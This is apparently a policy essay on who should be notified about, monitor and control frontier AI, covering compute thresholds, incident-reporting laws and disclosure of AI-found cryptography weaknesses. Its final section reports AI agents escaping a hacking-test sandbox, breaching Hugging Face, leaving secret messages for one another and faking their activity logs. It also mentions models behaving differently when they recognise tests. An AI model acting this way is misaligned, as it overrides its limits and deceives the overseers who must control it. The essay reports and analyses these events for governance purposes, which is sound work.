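# Who should be told about, monitor and control frontier AI

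## What can outsiders not see about frontier AI, and why does it matter?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which now also write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Few companies can train one, because training takes a data centre full of specialised chips running for months. These companies, the frontier developers, decide what to build, do most of the testing, use the model internally and choose how much to publish about it. Governments, independent researchers and the public learn about the model mostly from what the developers publish and from using the finished product.

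The gap matters because the risks that worry governments most (help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, systems that escape human control) can exist before a model goes on sale. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers cannot choose sensible goals for regulating a technology if they cannot see how it works and what people do with it. It gives the example of the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not deal with general-purpose models. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the case for telling governments more comes from people in the industry as well as from its critics.

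Proposals for closing the gap tend to conflate notification, monitoring and control. Notification means that a developer tells a named party about a model, a capability, a plan or an incident. Monitoring means that someone outside the team doing the work keeps observing or checking it. Control is the power to permit, restrict, direct or stop a model's training, use or release.

Suppose a company emails a government department the start date and expected size of an upcoming large training run. The department has been notified, but it cannot check the figures and has no power over the run. A research group that follows the data centre's construction and power use through satellite images and energy records is monitoring, even though nobody has notified it and nobody has to obey it. A court might have control, because it could order the company to stop, but it might not know the run exists until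 somebody sues.

### What the developer knows at each stage

Developers start planning a model long before they train it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates what a developer knows at each stage. Three to twelve months before training, it has design concepts, an approximate model size and a ceiling on the computing power available. One to three months before, it has an architecture, a preliminary training plan and a good idea of how much data it will use. Small-scale experiments then firm up the estimates, and the company commits its chips in roughly the last two weeks. These dates are approximations based on scant public information and informal conversations with employees. Outsiders might spot the data centre or hear of a big chip purchase, such as the 350,000 Nvidia H100s that Meta announced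 it was acquiring, but they would learn about the company's capacity and little about its plans.

Training usually lasts two to six months. During that time, the developer can track how much computation it has used and test unfinished versions of the model. The company that rents out the chips can see how heavily they are being used. This gives a regulator some help, unless the developer and the cloud company are close partners or the same firm. The details often stay private even after training ends. Erben and colleagues found that among the developers of the first wave of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it had divided up the computation.

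Outsiders can see least of internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff may work with versions that comply with any request, and may let them read the company's code, alter experiments or start more training runs. Internal systems produce none of the user reports, press coverage or independent research that public products do, so a regulator cannot find out on its own which systems exist, how capable they are or what they are doing. Kwon and Casper add that a company using its best model to design the next one is deciding what the public will get, and how soon, while nobody outside can observe the process.

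They contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with medicines, whose makers must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. The comparison is fair on access but weaker on what an inspector would do with that access, because the link between an AI model's capabilities and its actual danger is still poorly understood.

The developer knows which attacks its testers tried, how many rounds they had, which tools they gave the model and what failed, while outsiders usually get a summary. The testers' choices can all change the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, and some models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Without the full record, a reader can therefore learn rather little from a summary that reports no problems.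 The report also finds that policymakers have limited access to information on how developers test and monitor their models, and that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

Outsiders can learn much more about a model after its release, because millions of people start trying things that the testers did not think of. But the developer still holds the usage records and knows how often its safeguards fail. Companies differ widely in how much of this information they share.

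Outsiders may also not learn when something goes wrong or nearly does. Kolt and colleagues describe a public database of more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI, which they note covers only tangible harm from systems already in use. A model that tried something dangerous in the laboratory and failed would not appear in it, and the developer's own logs might be the only record.

### Counting computation

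A law has to specify which models it covers, preferably before anyone knows how dangerous they are. Most frontier AI rules so far use the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. These rules set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply.

California's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The EU's threshold is 10^25. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act presumes a model above this threshold matches or exceeds the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". A developer can try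 to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

For most language models a simple rule gives a decent estimate:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from what happens to each token. Running it forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to see how each parameter should change takes about four more. (Some models use only part of their network for any one token, and then only the active parameters count.)

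Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 34 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.4 \times 10^{13}) = 1.02 \times 10^{26}$$

That is just over California's threshold and about ten times the EU's. The rule works well on real models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the rule and 4.06 × 10^25 from a much more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Both figures are well above the EU threshold and well below California's.

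A second way to get the same number, more useful to an outsider, is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieve. An H100 chip can perform at most roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 chips would need about a month to train the model in the example, and the 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 would need about six months. So someone who knows the size of a cluster and how long it ran can roughly estimate the most computation a training run could have used, without seeing the model's design.

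Neither method is exact. The two can differ by a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses, and the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers, accepts estimates within 30%. With that margin, the developer of the example model could honestly report a total above or below the Californian threshold. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, towards a model's total. It does not count the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model can therefore gain a good part of a large one's ability while its total leaves out most of the computation behind that ability.

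This is one reason why computation is only a rough proxy for risk. Another is that training methods keep improving, so the same ability takes less computation each year and increasingly capable models fall below any fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A developer can also get better answers by letting a trained model work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none of them imposes any duty based on this kind of computation.

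Erben and colleagues defend thresholds, but they concede that computation is a poor guide to how well a model will do on any one task. This is awkward for a regulator who wants to know about a specific task, such as whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen.

The defence of compute thresholds is mainly that the alternatives are worse. A developer can estimate computation before training, and an outsider can partly check it afterwards. Computation also tracks cost, so thresholds tend to exclude small firms. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds some researchers in favour of thresholds, some against, and others who would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk itself. Erben and colleagues would use them to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and the case for that limited use looks sound. It offers little reassurance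 about less advanced models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

### Who there is to tell

Five public bodies matter most for what follows:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's model-testing body and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.
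- The National Security Agency is the US electronic intelligence agency, which also helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests models and does safety research for the British government.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53.

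### US reporting policy, 2023 to January 2025

The US government at first relied on promises from AI companies. In 2023 several leading developers agreed to report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. Some also offered the British government "early or priority access" to models for safety research. These commitments were voluntary, and the companies could decide for themselves what counted as keeping them.

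President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required the Commerce Department to make developers report some of this (Federal Register, 2023). They had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the parameters that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

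The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. So when Commerce explained in the Federal Register (2024) why it needed safety test results, it argued largely that the defence industry would have to rely on these models and that adversaries might use them.

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent system. Every quarter, a company would email the department about any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. The department would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours of work a year in total, a manageable burden for firms of that size. But on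 the timeline that Erben and colleagues reconstructed, a developer has little more than design concepts and a rough size six months before a run, so early notices would have been vague and later ones would have had to correct them.

The proposed rule was almost entirely a notification requirement. The Defense Production Act also allows the government to inspect premises and records, but the rule did not provide for inspections or give Commerce the power to delay or forbid a training run.

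President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalized its reporting rule, so the rule never took effect. State legislatures then wrote their own reporting requirements. In June 2026, the White House issued a new executive order, taking an approach that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as voluntary oversight, short of licensing.

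## Who needs to know what?

The reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have sent every developer's answers to a single office. That is simple to run, but it puts training plans, accident reports and tests for weapons-related abilities together, although few of the people who could use one of them need the others. For example, a hospital's security team can act on a warning about a new type of cyberattack without knowing how many chips trained the model that found it.

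### Sorting the information

Kolt and colleagues sort what a developer knows into three categories and name the recipients of each:

| Category | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical details of the best models, current and upcoming training runs, present and expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
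| Mitigations | Safeguards built into the model, security standards, screening of staff and customers, cases where these failed | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

Commercial sensitivity explains most of the split. A rival could use the details of a training run to catch up, so only the government gets them. Rivals hear about a near miss or a failed safeguard because they may have the same problem. Kolt and colleagues admit that the boundary is blurry. A better technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions reduces risk but also improves the product, and they leave open whether rivals should see it.

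Developers receive the shared material only if they contribute some of their own. This gives companies a reason to join and stops free riding. The rule suits lessons learned over years better than urgent warnings. If somebody finds a way to strip the safeguards from most models, nobody gains from telling a company last because it never contributed, since it still has millions of users.

The independent experts, from universities and civil society, would see about as much as the participating developers and would advise the government on what to ask for. A government recipient should have four qualities:

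- information security, so that it can protect what it receives
- technical competence, so that it understands the reports
- governance capacity, meaning the staff, money and legal authority to act on them
- independence, meaning a motive to act consistently and impartially.

Few agencies have all four, and Kolt and colleagues expect governments to need years to develop them. They suggest that reports on hacking could go to a cybersecurity agency and reports on pathogens to a biosecurity agency. That helps with competence, but each extra recipient makes it more likely that a secret will leak.

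### From discovery to defence

Joe O'Brien and colleagues, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), start from the people who could defend against a newly found capability and work out how to warn them early. ("Dual-use" means useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes.) Their process runs as follows:

1. A finder, such as a developer's own tester or an outside researcher, gets evidence that a model can do something that could seriously affect public safety.
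2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, a central clearinghouse. Some finders would have a legal duty to report and others would volunteer.
3. The coordinator sorts through the reports and passes the noteworthy ones to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies that are able to reduce the danger.
4. The defenders analyse the capability further and respond.

The idea resembles a long-standing custom in software security. A researcher who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the details become public only after the maker has fixed it. This custom fits AI capabilities imperfectly, because one maker can usually write a single fix for a software flaw, whereas a model that can design a new attack may leave thousands of organisations with something to repair. Other developers' models may also acquire the same ability during the repairs.

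Kolt and colleagues mostly want officials to understand the technology, while O'Brien and colleagues mostly want somebody to act before an attacker does. A workable system probably has to do both. Its weak point would be the coordinator, because it would hold the industry's most dangerous findings and could delay everyone else's response if it were slow.

### What each recipient could do, and what could go wrong

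Security agencies such as the NSA can check whether an attack works, compare it with what foreign spies are doing and strengthen military networks without a public announcement. But they also break into other people's systems as part of their work, so an agency that learns of an unrepaired weakness may be tempted to use it, which would leave the public exposed for longer.

Civilian regulators can set standards and hold companies to their own promises, and several laws already require companies to report incidents to them by a deadline. Regulators need test results and accounts of failures far more than a working attack. A regulator that has no use for a method of making a pathogen is better off without it, because a leak of the method could hurt anyone, while a leak of training plans would mainly hurt the developer.

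Legislators need to see the overall pattern more than any single report. They need to know how many serious incidents there were, whether the agencies acted on warnings and what powers the agencies turned out to lack. Totals and summaries can provide most of this information. Closed committee briefings can cover the rest, with some risk of leaks, because there are many legislators and staff, and politicians often gain from publicity.

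Developers can test their own models for a problem that a rival has found. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This is close to the reciprocal exchange that Kolt and colleagues proposed. The Forum has published little about how often members use the agreement, what they have shared or whether any company changed a model as a result, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

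Rivals OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The models were already public, so the tests required much less trust than sharing news of an unreleased model would. Such news can itself do harm, because a company that hears its competitor has reached some capability learns that it is possible and may hurry to match it. Competition authorities also have reason to worry when the largest firms in an industry meet privately to discuss their products.

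The people hit by an incident need information fastest. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The next month, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have stopped the attack by responding more quickly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A company in Hugging Face's position needs to know which systems the model entered, when, and how to shut it out, but not the model's architecture. The case for prompt and detailed notification is strongest here because telling the company carries little risk and its own security staff may be the only people able to limit the damage.

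Allied governments can protect their own networks and may spot errors in the original assessment. Each one also adds officials and computers that a spy could target, and the country that shares the information loses some control over it. (Sharing between states raises harder problems of its own.)

Most people can do little with a technical warning, but the many who run a small company's website or write software that others depend on can often act on it. Publicity also lets independent researchers check a claim and voters judge whether officials handled the issue well, but attackers read the same announcements.

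### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

In late 2026, AI companies had to decide whom to tell about a discovery that affected nearly everyone. Two older families of encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, protect most of the internet. A large quantum computer could break both, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, had issued post-quantum standards to replace them. Organisations were already switching, mostly slowly.

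US officials were the first to hear that AI might be able to break encryption. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The private talks began in the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

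Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, but he gave no date. At least one company outside the group of AI developers also knew something before the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who wrote that the company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details.

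The public heard on 2 December, when the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies judged that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch immediately. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call, according to Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. How much each company had heard beforehand is not public.

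On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had "promptly reported" these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

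The best public confirmation came on 3 December from Whitehouse, who said the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This is good evidence that the weakness is real, since a British technical agency has no evident reason to invent one, but weaker evidence about how severe it is. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about the discoverers to the NSA. No outside cryptographer has published a check of the findings.

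The events follow the steps described by O'Brien and colleagues fairly closely, with the companies as finders, the NSA and CAISI as coordinator and Cloudflare among the defenders. But no published rule determined which defenders would hear early, and an early briefing is valuable. A security company can use it to prepare its products ahead of competitors that were not briefed, and anyone briefed who trades cryptocurrencies could make money from it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged after the warnings and cybersecurity shares soared.

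The NSA does well on two of the four qualities, secrecy and especially competence. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Its authority is more limited, because NIST sets the standards that ordinary businesses follow. Its main weakness is independence, because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them for its own use. He has no evidence that it did, and says that only people with access to classified information could answer. This uncertainty is a drawback of making a codebreaking agency the main recipient.

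The NSA's role is also unclear. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly for fear that China might steal it. Two days later the agency said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). A private notification may therefore have led to an attempt at control, but the public cannot establish whether it did.

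### Secrecy or publicity?

The argument for secrecy is that it gives organisations time to replace the affected encryption. Each has to do this itself, because no single patch can repair a mathematical weakness. Attackers could use a published method immediately. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which suggests that the main threat for now is foreign states with large budgets. They are also the attackers most able to turn a published hint into a working attack.

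The extra time helps only if the secret lasts until the repairs are finished. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, but others are much further behind. Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a US order from June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. NIST has promised a faster schedule, but a reasonable guess is that many important systems will stay exposed for four years.

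A toy calculation shows how demanding that is. Suppose that each organisation that knows the secret has a chance *p* of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. With *n* organisations and *t* years, the chance that it survives is:

$$(1-p)^{nt}$$

If *p* is 3%, a secret shared by five organisations has about a 54% chance of lasting four years. With thirty organisations, the chance falls below 3%. The 3% is invented, and a careful agency might do much better, but warning more defenders still makes the secret likely to leak sooner. The secret could also be stolen. VandeHei points out that the AI companies are responsible for their own security. Government systems have been breached too. Nextgov, the news site that carried DiMolfetta's article, had reported in November that hackers got into an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National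 Intelligence.

The calculation also leaves out rediscovery, which doesn't require a leak. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. If those weaknesses are the same or closely related, a third team with a similar model could probably find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI use a version of this argument to defend their research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for looking for weaknesses, but it also implies that hiding them will protect people only for a while. A separate problem is that switching to better encryption later does not protect data that adversaries have already collected.

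Telling people only part of something can also cause trouble. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The agency did not say that these methods were broken, and none of them is currently approved for US national security systems anyway. Outsiders still read the list as a clue. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, while RSA might be fine as a stopgap. Prince advised people to assume that both were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was "broken".

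Cryptographers call a method broken once an attack takes much less work than its designers intended, even if the attack remains impractical. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer. An attack taking 2^100 steps would be about 270 million times faster and would count as a break, but it would still need around 10^30 steps, more than ten thousand times the number of operations in California's compute threshold. Nobody outside the secret knows whether the real figure is close to 2^100. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly.

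Soghoian complains that this guesswork leads to panic, and that panicked organisations upgrade badly. A rushed switch costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. As he understands it, the people who know the details have sworn secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. NIST could have given civilian organisations precise advice, but it posted one short statement late on 3 December that named no algorithms. In it, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, apparently in response to different research that Anthropic had just published.

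That research is an example of a more open process. On 16 November, Anthropic privately sent its results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards, to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists that advises on how to disclose a break. The US government also saw the results before publication. Anthropic published the work two weeks later, and on the same day CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gave readers an independent opinion. The new attack needs a quantum computer, and even against the smallest versions of the current standards it would take far more than 2^1000 operations. CIRG recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography and asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent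 on each.

Openness did not prevent confusion here either. Anthropic faced a backlash from security specialists who thought the danger remote, and many readers confused the lattice results with the undisclosed weaknesses. But anyone with the training could settle the argument by checking the mathematics. The same had been true in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack such as the one on HAWK is very easy to check, because others can run the discoverer's code and see whether it recovers the keys. A subtle speed-up is harder to check, and even a computer-verified proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

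Those cases were safe to publish because no system in use was at risk. But publishing code that proves a serious attack on working encryption would let anyone use the attack. A company could instead solve a public challenge, for example by forging a signature for a test key whose secret half nobody holds, without revealing its method. If the attack needs an enormous amount of computing, as VandeHei's account suggests, this demonstration would be expensive and might not be possible yet.

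On balance, the case for withholding the methods seems strong, at least until the most important systems have switched, but the case for withholding the names of the algorithms seems much weaker. Every organisation that runs a server is a potential defender and needs to know what to replace first, and there are far too many to brief in private. Official confirmation would help attackers decide where to focus their effort, but they could already get a short list from the published guidance. Without that confirmation, ordinary administrators had to choose between Valsorda's reading and Prince's.

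Somebody has to make that choice, and the US government has no obvious procedure for it. Its process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy, according to Soghoian, and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to help make these decisions. CIRG would be a natural place to find them, since several of its members had just kept Anthropic's lattice results private for two weeks and then explained them to the public.

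## What must developers report by law, to whom and how fast?

California's SB 53 did not require Anthropic or OpenAI to report the encryption weaknesses, because its emergency reporting duty covers incidents, and a mathematical discovery is not an incident, however dangerous. New York's law will work in much the same way. EU law also covers incidents, but it requires developers to send a notice much earlier as well, once they know how much computation a model will use.

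### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has begun to. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, has extra duties. Large or small, the company must report a critical safety incident, which can be any of four things:

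1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. (Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.)

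A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

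Only the fourth of SB 53's reporting triggers requires no harm. If a spy copied the weights of the most capable model in California, for example, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt.

The developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short, but it must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe what happened and state whether the company was using the model internally. Developers file it through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

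The state attorney general can sue only large developers, for up to $1 million per violation. A start-up with a huge training budget and few sales must still report, but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), describes it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires audits.

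The EU's rules come in two layers. The AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice then sets out how to comply, with a deadline for each type of harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
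- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Developers have more time to report a death than a failure of infrastructure, such as a power cut, which can spread while officials wait. The first report can be incomplete, but the developer must update it at least every four weeks and send a final version, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

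| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers above the same threshold with revenue over $500 million | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates |
| Trigger | Four types of incident, three of which require actual harm | Similar to California's | Reaching the compute threshold, or expecting to; serious incidents |
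| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two weeks for the threshold; 2 to 15 days for incidents |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests, but the state may pass reports to other officials | Similar to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
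| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue just above $500 million, California's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum is at least fifteen times that percentage, and the gap in dollars widens as the company grows.

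*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that no US state law yet covers as many models, risks or types of harm as the EU's rules. Much of the difference comes from how the laws define a reportable incident. A European regulator can ask about a single death or a damaged power grid, while most of California's reporting triggers concern bodily injury or a disaster.

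### Notice before anything goes wrong

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. Developers should have a good idea of the total by then, according to the timeline that Erben and colleagues reconstructed. The notice can therefore arrive before the model exists. In the notice, the developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

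To file an incident report, a company must decide that it has had a serious failure and then tell a regulator, perhaps while expecting lawsuits. The threshold notice only requires a calculation, so there is much less room for argument. The notice also gives officials time to ask questions before release, but they learn from it only that a large model is coming and almost nothing about what the model can do.

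California has no equivalent to the EU's system. Under SB 53, the first public document about a new model is a transparency report, which the developer can publish on the day of release. Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries about internal use, which might reveal a model earlier. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have come closest to the EU's system.

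The EU duty also has a gap. Kodama and Chen quote the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Companies may keep some of their most capable systems in that category, and one such system was involved in the best-known incident of 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach on a clock

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. A group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The order in which people found out matters more here than the method:

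- **May.** OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI.
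- **19 July.** OpenAI traced an intrusion inside its own network to its hacking tests.
- **20 July.** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it already had. Only then, as Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts, did OpenAI realise that the two companies were investigating the same incident.
- **21 July.** OpenAI (2026) told the public that its models were responsible.

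A spokesperson said OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the company has not published the dates. If the clock started on 20 July, the deadlines would have been as follows:

| Rule | Deadline | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | 21 July | Nothing public suggests such a danger |
| RAISE Act | 23 July | Not yet in force |
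| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Arguable, and not yet enforceable |
| SB 53, all other critical safety incidents | 4 August | No, according to the state |

Whether the EU's AI Act applied depends partly on the model. OpenAI described the more capable one as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, so the Act may not have covered it. The Act's exclusion for research would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, if customers in the EU could already use it.

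At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running.

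That explanation leaves out the fourth trigger, deception of the developer, which needs no injury. In late August, after Snow had given his view, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that they found agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear way of deceiving whoever monitors it. SB 53 excludes deception only in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. It is less clear whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase no court has interpreted. On the evidence now public, there is a reasonable argument that OpenAI should have filed a report by 4 August.

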